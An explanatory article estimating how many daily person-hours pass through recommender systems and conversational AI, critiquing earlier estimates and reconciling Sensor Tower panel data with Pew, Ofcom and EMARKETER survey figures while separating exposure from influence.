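# How much human attention passes through recommender systems and through conversational AI each day, and what the count says about influence

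## What is being compared, and the first estimates

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger stock, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The items may be posts, videos, films or products. Recommender systems produce Facebook's feed, YouTube's home page and Netflix's rows of suggestions. Conversational AI means chatbots and assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that use a language model to answer a user's messages. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it.

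An obvious way to compare the place of recommender systems and conversational AI in people's lives is to count the hours people spend with each. The count is useful, though harder to make than it looks, but it measures only exposure. Influence is the difference a system makes to what people believe, buy or do, and a service can hold someone's attention all evening without changing any of these. Much of the early writing on the subject confused exposure with influence.

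### A minute with each

When someone opens a video app, the software gathers candidates from an enormous stock, estimates how that person would respond to each, and sorts them by the estimate before the first video appears. *AI alignment* (Bojic, 2024) describes two classic ways of making the estimate. Content-based filtering looks for items that resemble what the user chose before, such as another film by the same director. Collaborative filtering looks for other users with similar tastes and offers what they rated highly. According to the DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026), the largest platforms today rank by predicted engagement, which in practice means signals like clicks, likes and time spent.

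The person then spends the minute watching something that a stranger made and the recommender chose. The same choice decides whether the stranger has an audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that on social media the algorithm largely determines who will hear a speaker.

During a minute with a chatbot, the user types a request on a subject they chose, waits a moment, and reads a newly generated reply. The system determines every word of that reply. The time spent typing has no real counterpart in a feed.

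Writers differ on where recommender systems end and conversational AI begins. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, whose 2019 estimate appears below, define recommenders as software that helps people choose among a large number of items. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* they treat the Facebook feed, YouTube, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram as central examples, and search engines, shopping sites and personal assistants as less central ones, because users of those have to state what they want. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) groups recommenders and assistants together as algorithms that suggest items or supply solutions to requests. Bojic goes furthest and writes that "ChatGPT is actually a recommender system, an AI search engine". A definition that wide may suit a study of what the technologies have in common, but it doesn't help in comparing them, since every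 chatbot hour would also be a recommender hour.

### Counting person-hours

The unit is the person-hour, one person using a system for one hour. For any service on any day:

**mediated person-hours = daily users × average hours per user × share of that time the system mediates**

A hypothetical video app with 10 million daily users who stay for half an hour on average takes up 5 million person-hours a day. A hypothetical chatbot with 15 million daily users who stay for six minutes takes up 1.5 million. If 60% of the app's viewing time comes from its own recommendations, and the rest from searches, subscriptions and links from friends, the recommender accounts for 3 million person-hours, which is still twice the chatbot's total.

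The chatbot is ahead by reach, though, with 15 million users to 10 million. Reach is the number of different people who use a service in a stated period, however long they use it. Both rankings are correct, because a person who asks one question adds as much to reach as a person who watches all evening, but adds almost nothing to hours.

Companies usually publish reach as daily, weekly or monthly active users, meaning people who used the service at least once in that period. These numbers are not interchangeable. If the invented chatbot had 40 million monthly users, multiplying that number by six minutes would give 4 million hours a day instead of 1.5 million. This mistake is easy to make because the monthly figure is the largest, so companies have every reason to put it in the headline.

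The share mediated is the most awkward term. Broad mediated time is all the time people spend on content that a system selected, ordered or wrote, and narrow mediated time is only the part spent on content the system recommended unasked. On Facebook, a cousin's holiday photographs are connected content, which comes from friends, groups or accounts the user follows. A clip from a page she has never heard of is recommended content. Facebook ranks both, so time spent on either is broad mediated time, but only time spent on the clip is also narrow mediated time.

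The narrow sense would exclude almost all chatbot hours, because the user asked for nearly everything on the screen. It seems more sensible to count all the time spent in chatbot conversations and to state which sense each recommender figure uses.

Several common uses fit badly under either sense. A search engine ranks pages, but only for someone who has just asked for them. A music service may choose songs for eight hours while the listener works and barely notices. Messaging apps take up much of the day and mostly deliver what one person sent another, without selecting anything. A software agent, a language model that carries out a long task by itself, can run all night on one instruction with nobody watching, so it adds many machine-hours but hardly any person-hours.

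### The estimate of 2019

An early estimate of the time people spend on recommender systems came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon made the estimate in May 2019 to show the size of the problem when they argued that "aligning" recommenders belonged among the movement's priorities. By "aligning" they meant designing the systems to serve what users would want on reflection, instead of to maximize clicks and time spent.

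Vendrov and Nixon had figures for three services. Facebook users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion hours a day in 2019, and Netflix reported 140 million in 2017. Vendrov and Nixon put the total at 2.4 billion user-hours a day. That is 100 million user-years a year, equivalent to 100 million people using the services 24 hours a day.

One billion, one billion and 140 million add up to 2.14 billion (about 89 million user-years), which is 260 million short of the stated total. The "more than" in YouTube's figure might cover part of the gap, as might Instagram and Twitter, which are listed as central examples but have no figures of their own. Vendrov and Nixon don't explain the difference, and they may have rounded to a number that divides neatly by 24.

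A bigger weakness is that they granted that recommenders do not power all of this time but made no deduction for it, which amounts to setting the recommenders' share at one. A share of one half would leave 1.07 billion hours a day, or about 45 million user-years each year. The estimate would still hold as an order of magnitude, which is all they claimed, and including the services missing from the list would raise it. But it is too loose to compare with a measured figure for chatbots, and it mixes data from two different years.

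Vendrov and Nixon then used the hours to estimate harm in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health economists use to add up gains and losses of different kinds. One QALY is a year of life in full health. They assumed that people's wellbeing while using existing recommenders was 1% lower than it would be with aligned ones. Over 100 million user-years, a 1% reduction comes to 1 million QALYs lost every year.

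The 1% is not based on any measurement. Vendrov and Nixon thought it was conservative, but said the true loss could be 100 times higher or lower, from 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. The top of that range equals the total number of user-years. It could be right only if every hour on these services were worthless compared with the aligned alternative, or if the harm extended well beyond the hours themselves. They suspected that it did, through effects on mental health and relationships. Vendrov wrote in a note on the final scores that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything" but was computing them anyway.

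The calculation multiplies a number of hours, taken from company figures, by a guessed effect per hour. Any error in the guess produces a proportional error in the result, even if the count of hours is accurate.

The guess also depends on the choice of baseline. Vendrov and Nixon compared existing recommenders with better ones, but someone else might compare them with no recommender at all, such as a chronological feed. In the comments, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender was sure that people would prefer its suggestions to a random selection, but said he did not know how to measure alignment beyond that. Another reader was less sure of even that, and had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the reader wanted.

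Vendrov and Nixon argued mainly that work on recommenders would also help with controlling far more capable AI systems, and the hours were a smaller part of their case. On the logarithmic scale that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses to rank world problems, they gave the direct harm from recommenders a total score of 20 to 23 and the spillover to AI risk 23 to 26. Climate change scored 20 on that scale, and AI risk as a whole scored 27.

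### From exposure to influence

A bolder argument, based only on YouTube, was circulating on the same forum by early 2020. Its premises were that people watch a billion hours of YouTube a day, that the site has 2 billion users, and that 70% of the viewing follows from recommendations. Its conclusion was that the YouTube algorithm has more control over the flow of information than any other algorithm, and that a handful of algorithms together have more than all human beings.

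The first half of this is a claim about hours, and if the inputs are right it yields 700 million hours a day in something close to the narrow sense. (If the 2 billion users are monthly users, fewer than 2 billion watch on a given day, and those who do average more than the half hour you get by dividing a billion hours by 2 billion.) The second half, that an algorithm controls more than all humans do, is unsupported, because the argument includes no measure of what parents, teachers, editors and friends control. YouTube's attention share, the fraction of people's total media time that goes to it, would help, and evidence of what users do differently when YouTube changes its ranking would help more. When a reader asked for a quantitative comparison with other causes, the reply was that the impact of recommenders is very hard to quantify, and it cited an experiment on Facebook's feed. An experiment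 is the right sort of evidence for influence, but its result doesn't depend on the billion-hour figure.

In the journal *Futures*, Bojic argues similarly on a larger scale, mostly from how many people the systems reach. He cites 5 billion internet users, 4.7 billion social media users, 5.4 billion Google searches a day in 2021, and about 2.9 billion active Facebook users in October 2022. He takes these statistics to show how much people are exposed to recommenders and how large the systems' "societal influence" is. He concludes that more than half of the world's population is in direct contact with recommenders every day, and that they affect society profoundly.

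The figures support the claim that exposure is wide, with some reservations. They count people who use the internet, who may not all use it daily. Bojic's definition also covers search engines, social media and chatbots, so almost anyone online counts as a recommender user, whatever they do there. And a large count can amount to little time. If we assume each search takes a minute, 5.4 billion searches come to 90 million person-hours, less than a tenth of the daily total YouTube claims.

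The paper is weaker on influence. Bojic treats the American initiative to ban TikTok as a demonstration of recommender systems' power, but it is mainly evidence of what some politicians feared. He cites research on effects, including a randomized experiment on Twitter's ranking, but answers his own question about the extent of the systems' influence with charts of user numbers, revenues, advertising spending and news habits.

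This matters for Bojic's main conclusion, that researchers neglect the subject. Of 31,790 publications on recommender systems in Scopus, an index of academic literature, he found 1,805 (a little under 6%) that dealt with misinformation, polarization, addiction, emotional contagion, privacy or bias. Only four of them concerned addiction. Bojic calls the overall share unsatisfactory given the systems' worldwide effect. He may well be right, but to judge that we need some idea of how large the effect is, and we can't get it from the number of people exposed.

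Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already made this point about Vendrov and Nixon's work. They opened by blaming recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, and Shah followed the four links they gave as evidence. Two led to news articles, which he set aside as unreliable. One led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he could not see how it related to damaged relationships. The last led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why they blamed recommenders when the cause could as easily be email. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem.

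Vendrov and Nixon accepted the criticism but did not change their 1% figure. In a note added to their essay on 18 October 2021, they conceded that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. That claim is fair for the spillover to AI safety. It is harder to accept for the estimate of a million QALYs, which assumes that recommenders make people worse off than they could be, by some definite amount, in every one of those hours.

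Shah also argued that changing a system with billions of users has low expected value without a definite problem to fix, because nobody can be confident whether a given change would help or hurt. A large user base magnifies any harm as well as any improvement. In the 2019 calculation, a 1% loss would be multiplied by the same 100 million user-years as a 1% gain.

Vendrov replied that some changes would very probably do good even if recommenders were causing no particular harm. His examples were ranking by what users judge worthwhile in retrospect, letting users say in plain language what they want, and opening the systems to outside researchers. Shah was not persuaded. He suggested that people asked for their considered judgement might vote out all their "unvirtuous fun" and then leave because the service had become dull. People who could search in plain language might use it to collect proof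 that their political opponents are terrible. Both Shah's objections and the benefits Vendrov expected were hypothetical.

Evidence published since then does not settle the direction of the effect. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Guess, Knox, Stewart and colleagues (2025) detected no polarizing effect from more partisan video recommendations among just under 9,000 users, though they could not rule out effects from long exposure. In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) describes a study in *Science* in which reordering people's feeds on X did affect polarization.

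## App and web measurement panels

Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate on three company figures from two different years. Anyone repeating it today can get figures for both sides of the comparison from one supplier, for the same year and in the same unit. Market-research firms record what people do on a sample of phones and computers, then scale the records up to whole countries. The results, known as panel data, include apps whose owners don't publish figures on time spent.

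Much of what newspapers report about time in apps comes from one such firm, Sensor Tower. It sells its data to app publishers and advertisers, and its free reports also serve as advertising, with invitations to request a demonstration throughout. The numbers may still be right, but the firm has more reason to publish a striking total than to discuss its uncertainty, and none of the totals below comes with a margin of error.

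### From a sampled phone to a world total

The firm first has to get its software onto people's devices. According to Sensor Tower's *Responsibly Sourced Data*, millions of people share their usage data in return for the company's apps, which remove identifying details before any data leaves the device. Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), a sceptical technology blog post, describes these apps. ActionDash and StayFree track screen time. Adblock Luna removes advertisements by sending all of a phone's internet traffic through a private network, whose operator can see which apps and sites the phone uses. A music game in the collection probably contributes little data, because phones normally prevent one app from observing another.

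The firm then scales up the panel's usage to estimate the whole country's. Suppose a country has 50 million Android phones and the panel includes 10,000 of them. One day 3,000 of the panel's phones open a certain video app, for 40 minutes on average. If the panel resembles the country, 15 million phones opened the app that day and people spent 10 million hours in it. The firm does something like this for every app, country and operating system, sorts the apps into categories and adds up the hours. The real models are proprietary and use more inputs.

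Suppose 30% of the phones in a panel opened a video app. With 10,000 phones, chance would typically put that figure off by about half a percentage point, and with millions it would hardly matter. But a larger panel doesn't correct for who joins it. If people who install screen-time trackers watch more video than their neighbours, the true share for the country might be only 25%. The estimate would then be a fifth too high, whether the panel had ten thousand phones or ten million.

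Daring Fireball suspected a bias of this kind. ActionDash and StayFree advertise to people who want to break a phone addiction, and since iPhones and Android phones already come with free timers, people who install another one are unusual. They may use their phones more than average, which is why they want help, or less, because the help works, so it isn't clear whether the totals are too high or too low.

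A ratio between two categories is more reliable than either total. If panellists use everything 20% more than other people do, both totals are too high by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. The ratio is wrong only if panellists lean towards one category more than other people do. For example, they may be quicker than most people to try a chatbot, which would make AI's share look too large.

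Daring Fireball also complained that nobody can check the results. Unlike election polls, app estimates are never tested against a public count. The complaint is fair for readers, but customers who run apps can compare the estimates with their own logs, and they would presumably leave a firm that was badly wrong about large apps. Sensor Tower also uses data from developers, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026), a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The *Data Usage Policy* of data.ai, an app-data service that refers press requests to Sensor Tower, forbids subscribers to publish estimates of active users or time spent without permission.

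Usage is harder to estimate for new apps than for old ones. When Meta launched Threads in July 2023, a Sensor Tower director told CNBC that the launch had broken "the Sensor Tower models". Generative AI apps have been growing severalfold a year, so their totals are probably less reliable than Facebook's.

App measurements also depend on what counts as use. T-Mobile, the American phone carrier, collects records from about 8 million of its contract customers' Android phones on any given day, and it logs an event whenever an app is "in focus" rather than running in the background. Under a rule like this, music played all day with the screen off would add very little time, and a feed left open on an unattended phone would count until the screen went off. Sensor Tower's totals seem to include some of this unattended time. Its 20 largest app categories by hours in 2025 include one led by POCO Launcher,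 which displays the home screen on some Android phones, and another led by a clock app.

The largest known gap is in China. Android users there mostly get apps from domestic stores, which Sensor Tower doesn't cover, so its Chinese figures include only Apple devices. They omit Android hours spent on both Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao. Without a count of those hours, we can't tell whether including them would raise or lower the ratio.

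### The 2025 comparison

Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026), a press release from January, puts the time people spent on social platforms in 2025 at nearly 2.5 trillion hours, out of 5.3 trillion in all mobile apps. The report it announced, Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026), gives 48 billion hours for generative AI apps. Per day, this comes to:

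- social apps: 2.5 trillion ÷ 365 ≈ 6.8 billion hours
- generative AI apps: 48 billion ÷ 365 ≈ 130 million hours

People spent about 52 hours in social apps for every hour in generative AI apps. Social apps accounted for 47% of all app time, and generative AI apps accounted for a little under 1%.

These figures are consistent with one another. People spent about 14.5 billion hours a day in apps, and Sensor Tower's average user spends 3.6 hours a day in them, which implies roughly 4 billion users. Dividing the 6.8 billion social hours among those users gives about 1.7 hours each, in line with the report's "more than 90 minutes". The check is rough because the average excludes China. Since all these figures come from the same models, their agreement rules out little beyond an arithmetic error.

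The 6.8 billion hours include everything people do inside the apps, so they are an upper limit on broad mediated time and don't show how much of it a recommender ranked. The share of time spent on Reels, Meta's short-video feed, partly indicates how much was spent on recommended content. On American Android phones, that share was 46% on Instagram and 29% on Facebook.

#### What the categories contain

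YouTube is in the social category, along with TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Snapchat. Sensor Tower ranks YouTube first among them for time spent in one list and TikTok first in another, without explaining the difference. WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram and WeChat are in a separate messaging category, which suits a comparison with recommenders. However, the report also uses "social media apps" for a wider group that includes messaging and live streaming and totals 3.4 trillion hours, and using that figure by mistake gives a ratio of 71 to 1.

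Netflix and Spotify belong to other categories, so the 2.5 trillion hours don't cover all recommender systems. The figure leaves out one of the three services in the 2019 estimate.

The AI category is broader than conversational AI. It includes assistants such as ChatGPT, companions such as Character AI, and content generators such as Suno, which makes songs. EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category* (2026), a chart based on the same report, shows that time spent on AI assistants grew by 30.3 billion hours in 2025, and Sensor Tower gives that growth as 426%. Time spent on assistants therefore rose from about 7 billion hours to about 37 billion, which leaves about 11 billion for companions and content generators together.

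Conversational AI includes talking to a companion but mostly excludes generating songs. The conversational total for apps is therefore between 37 and 48 billion hours, which puts the ratio between 67 to 1 and 52 to 1.

Sensor Tower counts Adobe Acrobat Reader as an AI assistant because Adobe added a chatbot to it, although most people use it to read PDFs. It counts Acrobat's downloads only from the date the chatbot was added. If it counts hours the same way, time spent reading a contract in Acrobat now counts as time with AI. The resulting error can't be large, because Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly 90% of all time in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, and Acrobat shares the rest with every other assistant. The venture capital firm a16z leaves products that merely added AI features, such as Canva and Notion, out of its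 ranking of AI products, but that ranking is based on visits and monthly users, not hours.

The category also misses some AI use. Google builds Gemini into Android, and Sensor Tower warns that download figures don't capture this. App categories also can't be used to isolate AI answers on a search page or a writing assistant inside an email program.

#### Adding the web

Many people use chatbots in a browser, which app data don't include. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) covers desktop and mobile browsers in 56 countries and territories. People there spent nearly 443 billion hours on social websites in 2025, including 283 billion on YouTube. They spent 67.8 billion hours on AI assistant websites.

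Apps accounted for only about two-fifths of the measured time on AI but 85% of the measured time on social media, so the app-only ratio of 52 to 1 overstates the gap. With web use included, people spent about 2.94 trillion hours on social media and about 116 billion on AI. That is roughly 8 billion hours a day against 315 million, or 25 to 1.

Hours and users give different impressions here. In December 2025 about 110 million American users of the ten leading AI services used only the apps, more than half of a total that Sensor Tower puts above 200 million. People stay longer at a computer, however. Desktop machines had more than 70% of all web time in 2025, with fewer than half of the visits worldwide in the latest quarter. (The 200 million is a sum over ten services, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears in it twice. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* converts it to roughly 60% of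 the American population, which is too high for that reason.)

For 2025, 25 to 1 is a better figure than 52 to 1 because it uses data from the same year and covers both apps and browsers. But the web data come from fewer countries than the app data, and neither dataset covers televisions. The ratio therefore leaves out YouTube watched on television, which makes it too low. The web report's methods page states that a visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, but it doesn't explain how Sensor Tower times a page that someone leaves open. Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar, which people often keep open all day, are all among the 20 leading sites by hours, and people may also keep a chatbot open while they work.

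A second panel that measured hours for both categories worldwide would help to check Sensor Tower's numbers. EMARKETER's chart, *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, and Greider's (2026) post on Sensor Tower's own blog, *Why AI Leaders Are So Focused On Image Generation*, all repeat those numbers, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. T-Mobile's records are independent, but they cover only one American carrier's Android customers and can't support a world total.

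### The figures for 2026

In a June 2026 release, Sensor Tower projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of the year, or about 200 million hours a day over 181 days. The same release gives about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter, or about 255 million a day over 90 days. Together they come to about 455 million hours a day.

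People spent 6.8 billion hours a day in social apps in 2025, about 15 times the AI total. Much of the drop from the earlier ratio of 52 to 1 comes from how the ratios were calculated, so it doesn't show that AI more than tripled its relative share in a few months. The 15 to 1 ratio compares AI use in apps and browsers in 2026 with social media use in apps alone in 2025. Adding the 2025 hours on social websites raises it to about 18 to 1. Correcting for the difference in years would raise it a little further if social media use kept growing in 2026.

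| What is compared | Social media, hours a day | Generative AI, hours a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, 2025 | 6.8 billion | 130 million | 52 to 1 |
| Websites, 2025 | 1.2 billion | 185 million | 6.5 to 1 |
| Apps and websites, 2025 | 8 billion | 315 million | 25 to 1 |
| Social apps in 2025, AI apps and websites in 2026 | 6.8 billion | 455 million | 15 to 1 |
| Apps and websites, social in 2025 and AI in 2026 | 8 billion | 455 million | 18 to 1 |

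On the fairest reading, the ratio fell from 25 to 1 in 2025 to about 18 to 1 in early 2026. The 2026 figure relies on a projection, because the release came out on 16 June, two weeks before the half-year ended. It also combines a half-year of app use with a single quarter of web use.

The web series may not be continuous either. The release reports that web hours grew 41% over the year, which implies about 16.3 billion hours in the first quarter of 2025. The total for 2025 was 67.8 billion, so the other three quarters would have averaged about 17 billion each. Web use would then have been nearly flat for most of 2025 before jumping by a third at the start of 2026. That is possible, but the release covers generative AI websites and the annual figure covers AI assistants, so the two lists of sites may differ.

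### Two apparent conflicts

Sensor Tower has published two different totals for time spent in generative AI apps in the first half of 2025. In 2025 it reported 15.6 billion hours, a figure that appears in The Express Tribune's *GenAI apps double revenue to $1.87 billion, hit 1.7b downloads in 2025* and in The Star's *Generative AI apps have already raked in nearly US$2bil this year* (2025). By June 2026 it was reporting 17.2 billion hours, 10% more.

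The company must have revised either its estimates of use or its list of AI apps, since both figures are totals and different denominators can't explain this. A longer list is plausible because the January 2026 report sorts apps by a classification "as of January 2026", and moving an existing app into the AI category could add its past hours to the total. The June release doesn't give a reason, so revision is an inference, though it is hard to see another explanation.

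It is also unclear whether the 48 billion hours for 2025, published between the two, already include the change. If they don't, and the second half of the year needs the same correction, the total would be about 53 billion and the ratio for apps would fall modestly, from 52:1 to 47:1. The firm's revision of a finished period changed the total by a tenth, which gives some indication of how precise these figures are.

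The other conflict is between two estimates of the time people spend using ChatGPT. The Express Tribune reported average use of 16 minutes a day in early 2025. A year later, *State of AI 2026*, a post on Sensor Tower's blog, gave about 215 minutes per user per month, or about 7 minutes a day when averaged over the month (Huang, 2026). The difference is not good evidence that use of ChatGPT fell by more than half, and the time people spent in AI apps was doubling over the same period.

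Here the different denominators explain the gap. The Express Tribune also reported that users opened ChatGPT on 12.1 days a month. If the 16 minutes refer only to days when someone used the app, the monthly total was 16 × 12.1, or about 194 minutes. An increase from 194 to 215 minutes is 11% in a year, which is unremarkable. If the 16 minutes referred to every day of the month, the earlier total would be close to 490 minutes.

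Neither article specifies which days the average covers, but the number of users offers a way to check. Sensor Tower reports that the ChatGPT app reached 1 billion monthly users in May 2026. At 215 minutes each, they would have spent about 3.6 billion hours in the app that month, or a little under 120 million a day. That would leave a plausible 80 million of the 200 million daily hours in generative AI apps for all the others. If a billion users each spent 16 minutes in the app every day, the total would be 267 million hours a day, a third more than for the whole category.

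## Surveys and time diaries

A measurement panel can record when a phone opened ChatGPT and for how long, but not whether the owner was drafting a work letter or asking about a rash, or whether someone else was using the phone. Researchers learn these things by asking. They can also draw addresses at random from a whole country and so reach people who have never used a chatbot, whereas a firm like Sensor Tower gets data from whoever installs its apps. The weakness of surveys is that people are poor at estimating how long they spend on anything.

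### What people can report

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* reports that 49% said yes when asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

The figure was 33% in August 2024, but Pew has since changed the wording. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026, so the new wording probably doesn't exaggerate the growth.

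Pew also asked about seven chatbots by name. It found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, more than twice the share who use any chatbot, which gives some idea of how much the users overlap in Sensor Tower's American total for ten AI services.

Among chatbot users, 86% use them to search for information, 51% for fun, 42% for medical advice, 20% for emotional support and 8% for companionship. Among users with jobs, 63% use them for tasks at work, or 38% of all employed adults. These percentages count people and are a poor guide to how much time they spend on each use. A programmer who works with a chatbot for five hours a day and once asked it about a sore knee counts once under work and once under medical advice.

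The other half of American adults don't use chatbots, including roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers and 29% not knowing how to use one. Only 5% thought it highly likely that they would start within a year. Halving the average hours per user therefore gives the average per American adult.

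Shared screens make it harder to measure the use of recommender systems than the use of chatbots. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, put YouTube viewing on television sets at 19 minutes per person a day in 2025, up from 9 in 2022. Viewing on all devices connected in the home came to 41 minutes. A panel of phones and computers would therefore miss almost half of the YouTube that people in Britain watch at home. Recording what the television plays wouldn't fully solve this, because three people who watch one set for an hour spend three person-hours, so researchers would also need to know who was in the room.

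Surveys can also miss recommender systems, because few people think of a feed as AI. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 2% named social media. In the same sample, 51% said they "interact with" AI at least once a day, although only 24% use a chatbot that often. The difference could come from feeds, search summaries, smart speakers or customer-service lines. Pollsters avoid this problem by asking about YouTube or TikTok by name, but we then have to assume that a recommender chose much of what people saw there.

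### Daily use of apps and chatbots

The clearest comparison comes from a survey of teenagers that covered both kinds of system. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. About three-quarters used YouTube every day, 61% TikTok, 55% Instagram and 46% Snapchat. About three in ten used a chatbot every day, compared with 20% for Facebook.

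The gap between social platforms and chatbots is wider for heavy use. About 36% of the teenagers said they used at least one of five social platforms "almost constantly", while 16% said they used chatbots either "almost constantly" or "several times a day".

Pew surveyed adults about social media in 2025 and about chatbots a year later. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports how often 5,123 adults used four platforms, based on a survey conducted between 24 February and 2 March 2025. *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks down the 2026 chatbot figures by age. Pew drew both samples from its standing panel, whose members it recruits by random sampling of home addresses.

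| US adults who use it daily | Facebook, 2025 | YouTube, 2025 | TikTok, 2025 | Any chatbot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| 18–29 | 49% | 66% | 47% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 58% | 54% | 28% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 54% | 45% | 17% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 27% | 5% | 7% |

Chatbots in early 2026 had the same daily reach as TikTok a year earlier, but their users were older. TikTok was well ahead among people under 30, and chatbots were slightly ahead in every other age group. The comparison somewhat favors chatbots because their figures are a year newer, and the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% over that year.

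Twice as many American adults use YouTube daily as use a chatbot daily, and among teenagers the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. Sensor Tower's worldwide ratio of hours for 2025, which covers all social media, was 25 to 1. These ratios measure different things, but most of the difference presumably comes from how long people stay and from many people using several social apps a day. Pew didn't ask about minutes, so its surveys can't test this.

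British figures on AI use look similar. Ofcom surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 or over between 29 September and 28 November 2025. The share using AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 54%, according to the BBC's *Fewer UK adults posting on social media, Ofcom finds* (2026). Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026), a trade-press summary of the same research, reports that 89% of adult internet users use at least one social media platform. "AI tools" may include more than chatbots, and neither the 54% nor the 89% refers to daily use.

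Ofcom measures time online through a device panel run by the research company Ipsos. The *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025) reports that British adults spent 4 hours 30 minutes a day online in May 2025 on personal phones, tablets and computers. Visitors to YouTube averaged 51 minutes a day there, excluding viewing on television sets. The averages were 43 minutes for Facebook and Messenger combined, 28 for TikTok and 20 for Instagram.

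Each average covers everyone who visited in the month, including on days they didn't visit. TikTok had 27.3 million monthly visitors but only 10.4 million on a typical day. At 28 minutes each, the monthly visitors spent about 12.7 million hours a day on it, or 74 minutes for each person who opened the app that day. Multiplying the 28 minutes by the number of daily visitors would undercount the hours by more than half.

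The same method gives about 39 million hours a day for YouTube's 46.3 million monthly visitors. For ChatGPT, Ofcom reports only web visits, 252 million in August 2025, or about 8 million a day. Ofcom gives no duration, but if each visit lasted ten minutes, the total would be about 1.4 million hours a day. This excludes the ChatGPT app, which would have to add about 38 million hours a day to match YouTube.

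Chatbots are further behind recommender platforms when only news use is counted. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, an online survey across 48 countries and territories, 7% of respondents, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news in a given week. By comparison, 36% of respondents used Facebook for news and 30% used YouTube. Pew found a higher figure for chatbots, 13% of American adults, partly because it asked whether people ever get news from them.

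### Time with AI at work

A large part of chatbot use happens on the job, while few people watch TikTok for work. Ofcom's panel excludes work devices, so it misses most of this chatbot use, as will a panel of personal phones.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeatedly surveyed American workers about their use of generative AI. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), they estimated that workers spent 5.7% of all working hours using it in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. Total working hours include those of people who never use generative AI.

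For someone with an eight-hour day:

480 minutes × 0.057 ≈ 27 minutes per worker per working day

If about 38% of workers use AI for their jobs, as in Pew's survey, those workers must average around 70 minutes each working day. That is plausible for a programmer who keeps an assistant open all morning, but it seems high for someone who occasionally has an email tidied up. The figure also depends on what people count as using AI. A worker who asks for a paragraph and then spends twenty minutes rewriting it might report one minute or twenty-one.

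Averaged over a seven-day week, 27 minutes becomes about 20 minutes a day. Pew found that 59% of adults were in paid work, so the average across all adults is about 12 minutes a day.

### The forecast of 16 minutes a day

EMARKETER's *Adults Will Spend 16 Minutes per Day With GenAI in 2026* (2026) forecasts the time spent on all generative AI use, at work and elsewhere. EMARKETER is a market-research firm whose customers are mostly advertisers. Its analysts build the forecast from other firms' estimates, company reports, interviews and trends in device use. One of them said on the firm's podcast that he didn't think anyone else had such a forecast, so there may be no comparable forecast to check it against.

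The 16 minutes are an average over every adult in the United States, including those who don't use AI. With roughly 270 million adults:

270 million × 16 ÷ 60 ≈ 72 million person-hours a day

Active users average 32 minutes, according to EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026). If 32 minutes per user comes to 16 per adult, half of all adults must be users, which matches Pew's 49%. The agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence, because a forecast assembled from other people's research may well have drawn on Pew's. (The match with The Express Tribune's 16 minutes for ChatGPT users is a coincidence.)

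Pew's frequencies allow a stricter test of EMARKETER's average. If people who use chatbots "several times a week" do so on four days out of seven, and those who use them less often do so once a fortnight, then about 31% of adults use one on an average day. They would need to spend some 50 minutes each to produce EMARKETER's average. Sensor Tower's figures for the ChatGPT app imply less than 20 minutes on days when people use it. Those figures are worldwide and exclude use on computers, so EMARKETER's forecast could be right, but it requires many people to have long sessions.

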